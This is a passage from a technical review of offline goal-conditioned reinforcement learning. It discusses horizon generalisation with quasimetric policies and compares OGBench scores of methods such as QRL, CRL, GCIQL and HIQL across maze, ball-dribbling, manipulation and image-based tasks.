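Suppose such a policy always takes the best route to goals up to 10 steps away. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint 10 steps away. The policy heads for the distant goal as it would head for the waypoint, so it takes the best route to the distant goal too. The same argument extends the policy's range to 40 steps, then 80, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that this works for policies that follow a quasimetric, the kind of distance QRL learns. The proof assumes the policy succeeds at every short journey from every state. The result therefore covers new pairs of familiar places, as in OGBench's stitch data, but not new places, as in the Procgen test mazes.

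In practice, a policy loses some of its success each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction that survives η. At eight times the original distance, a policy with η = 0.8 keeps 51% of its success and one with η = 0.5 keeps 12.5%. The value 0.5 is also a threshold. Each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before, so the total distance covered, weighted by the success rate, is

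1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

This sum equals 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η is below 0.5, and it grows without limit otherwise.

In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for versions of CRL that use straight-line distance between learned codes, and about 0.8 for a contrastive method with a quasimetric network. Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated ant on journeys of at most 10 metres and tested it on longer ones. Some methods generalised better than others, but none generalised perfectly. In tests of up to 50 metres in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid, the quasimetric network again kept more of its success than a standard network.

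They used their own environments, but OGBench's stitch datasets pose a similar problem, and the giant maze is twice the size of the large one. The share of its large-maze success that a method keeps in the giant maze is therefore a rough estimate of η. With the point agent and stitch data, only QRL keeps any of its success, about 60%. This fits the theory and may partly explain QRL's unusual success in the point mazes.

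QRL falls from 18 to 0 with the ant. It already misses two fifths of the goals in the medium maze, so it may not complete short journeys reliably enough for the argument to apply.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* reports that its method, DCRL, raised the best average on the five hardest long OGBench tasks from 55 to 64. The paper presents this as better value learning over long distances, not as generalisation from short training routes to long test routes.

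### Predicting one benchmark from another

CRL and GCIQL show how little success on one task can reveal about another. In *OGBench*, Park and colleagues observe that CRL excels at locomotion and does poorly at manipulation, while GCIQL does the opposite. But the reversal also occurs within locomotion, because OGBench includes a task in which the ant dribbles a ball across an open arena:

| Method | Ant, large maze | Ant with ball, open arena | Robot arm, household scene |
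|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| GCIVL | 16 | 47 | 42 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 50 | 51 |
| QRL | 75 | 8 | 5 |
| CRL | 83 | 23 | 19 |
| HIQL | 91 | 58 | 38 |

The first two columns use the same ant, trained on the same general kind of recording. Yet except for HIQL's, the scores with the ball are within 5 points of those for the robot arm and very different from those in the maze. This suggests that what a robot has to move may matter more than the type of robot. In the maze it only has to move itself, but in the other two tasks it has to move something else.

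One possible reason is that CRL's classifier can often distinguish later states from random ones by the robot's own position, without using the ball's. If so, a goal that contained only the ball's position should help. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests in *Recursive Value Learning* used such reduced goals and CRL still scored 1 or less in the two largest puzzles.

The random script may be a bigger problem in the puzzles. After many presses, the lights could show almost any pattern, whichever button the arm pressed first. CRL therefore gets almost no signal about distant goals, as in the explore mazes, whereas GCIQL's estimates don't depend on what the script did next. Park and colleagues don't settle what causes the reversal, and ask whether a better way to learn the value of recorded behaviour would be enough for manipulation.

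GCIQL's advantage at manipulation also depends on what the policy observes:

| Task | GCIQL, numbers | CRL, numbers | GCIQL, images | CRL, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 34 | 83 | 4 | 84 |
| One cube | 68 | 19 | 30 | 31 |
| Household scene | 51 | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 95 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With images, CRL still leads in the maze, but GCIQL no longer leads in the other three tasks. GCIQL's scores with exact object positions are therefore no reason to expect it to beat CRL on a camera-guided arm.

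Even in the large ant maze, CRL's lead varies with the dataset, from 15 to 19 points on D4RL's data to 49 points on OGBench's. Park and colleagues' 2024 study of policy errors also compared the two ways of learning values in its goal-reaching version of the maze, and both averaged 58 with DDPG+BC. Those averages include runs on very small datasets, which may hide a lead on larger ones.

A benchmark result should be a better guide to a new task when the benchmark task resembles it more closely. For a camera-guided arm that rearranges household objects, the most relevant OGBench result is probably the one from the image-based household scene, where HIQL scored 49 and no other method scored more than 25.
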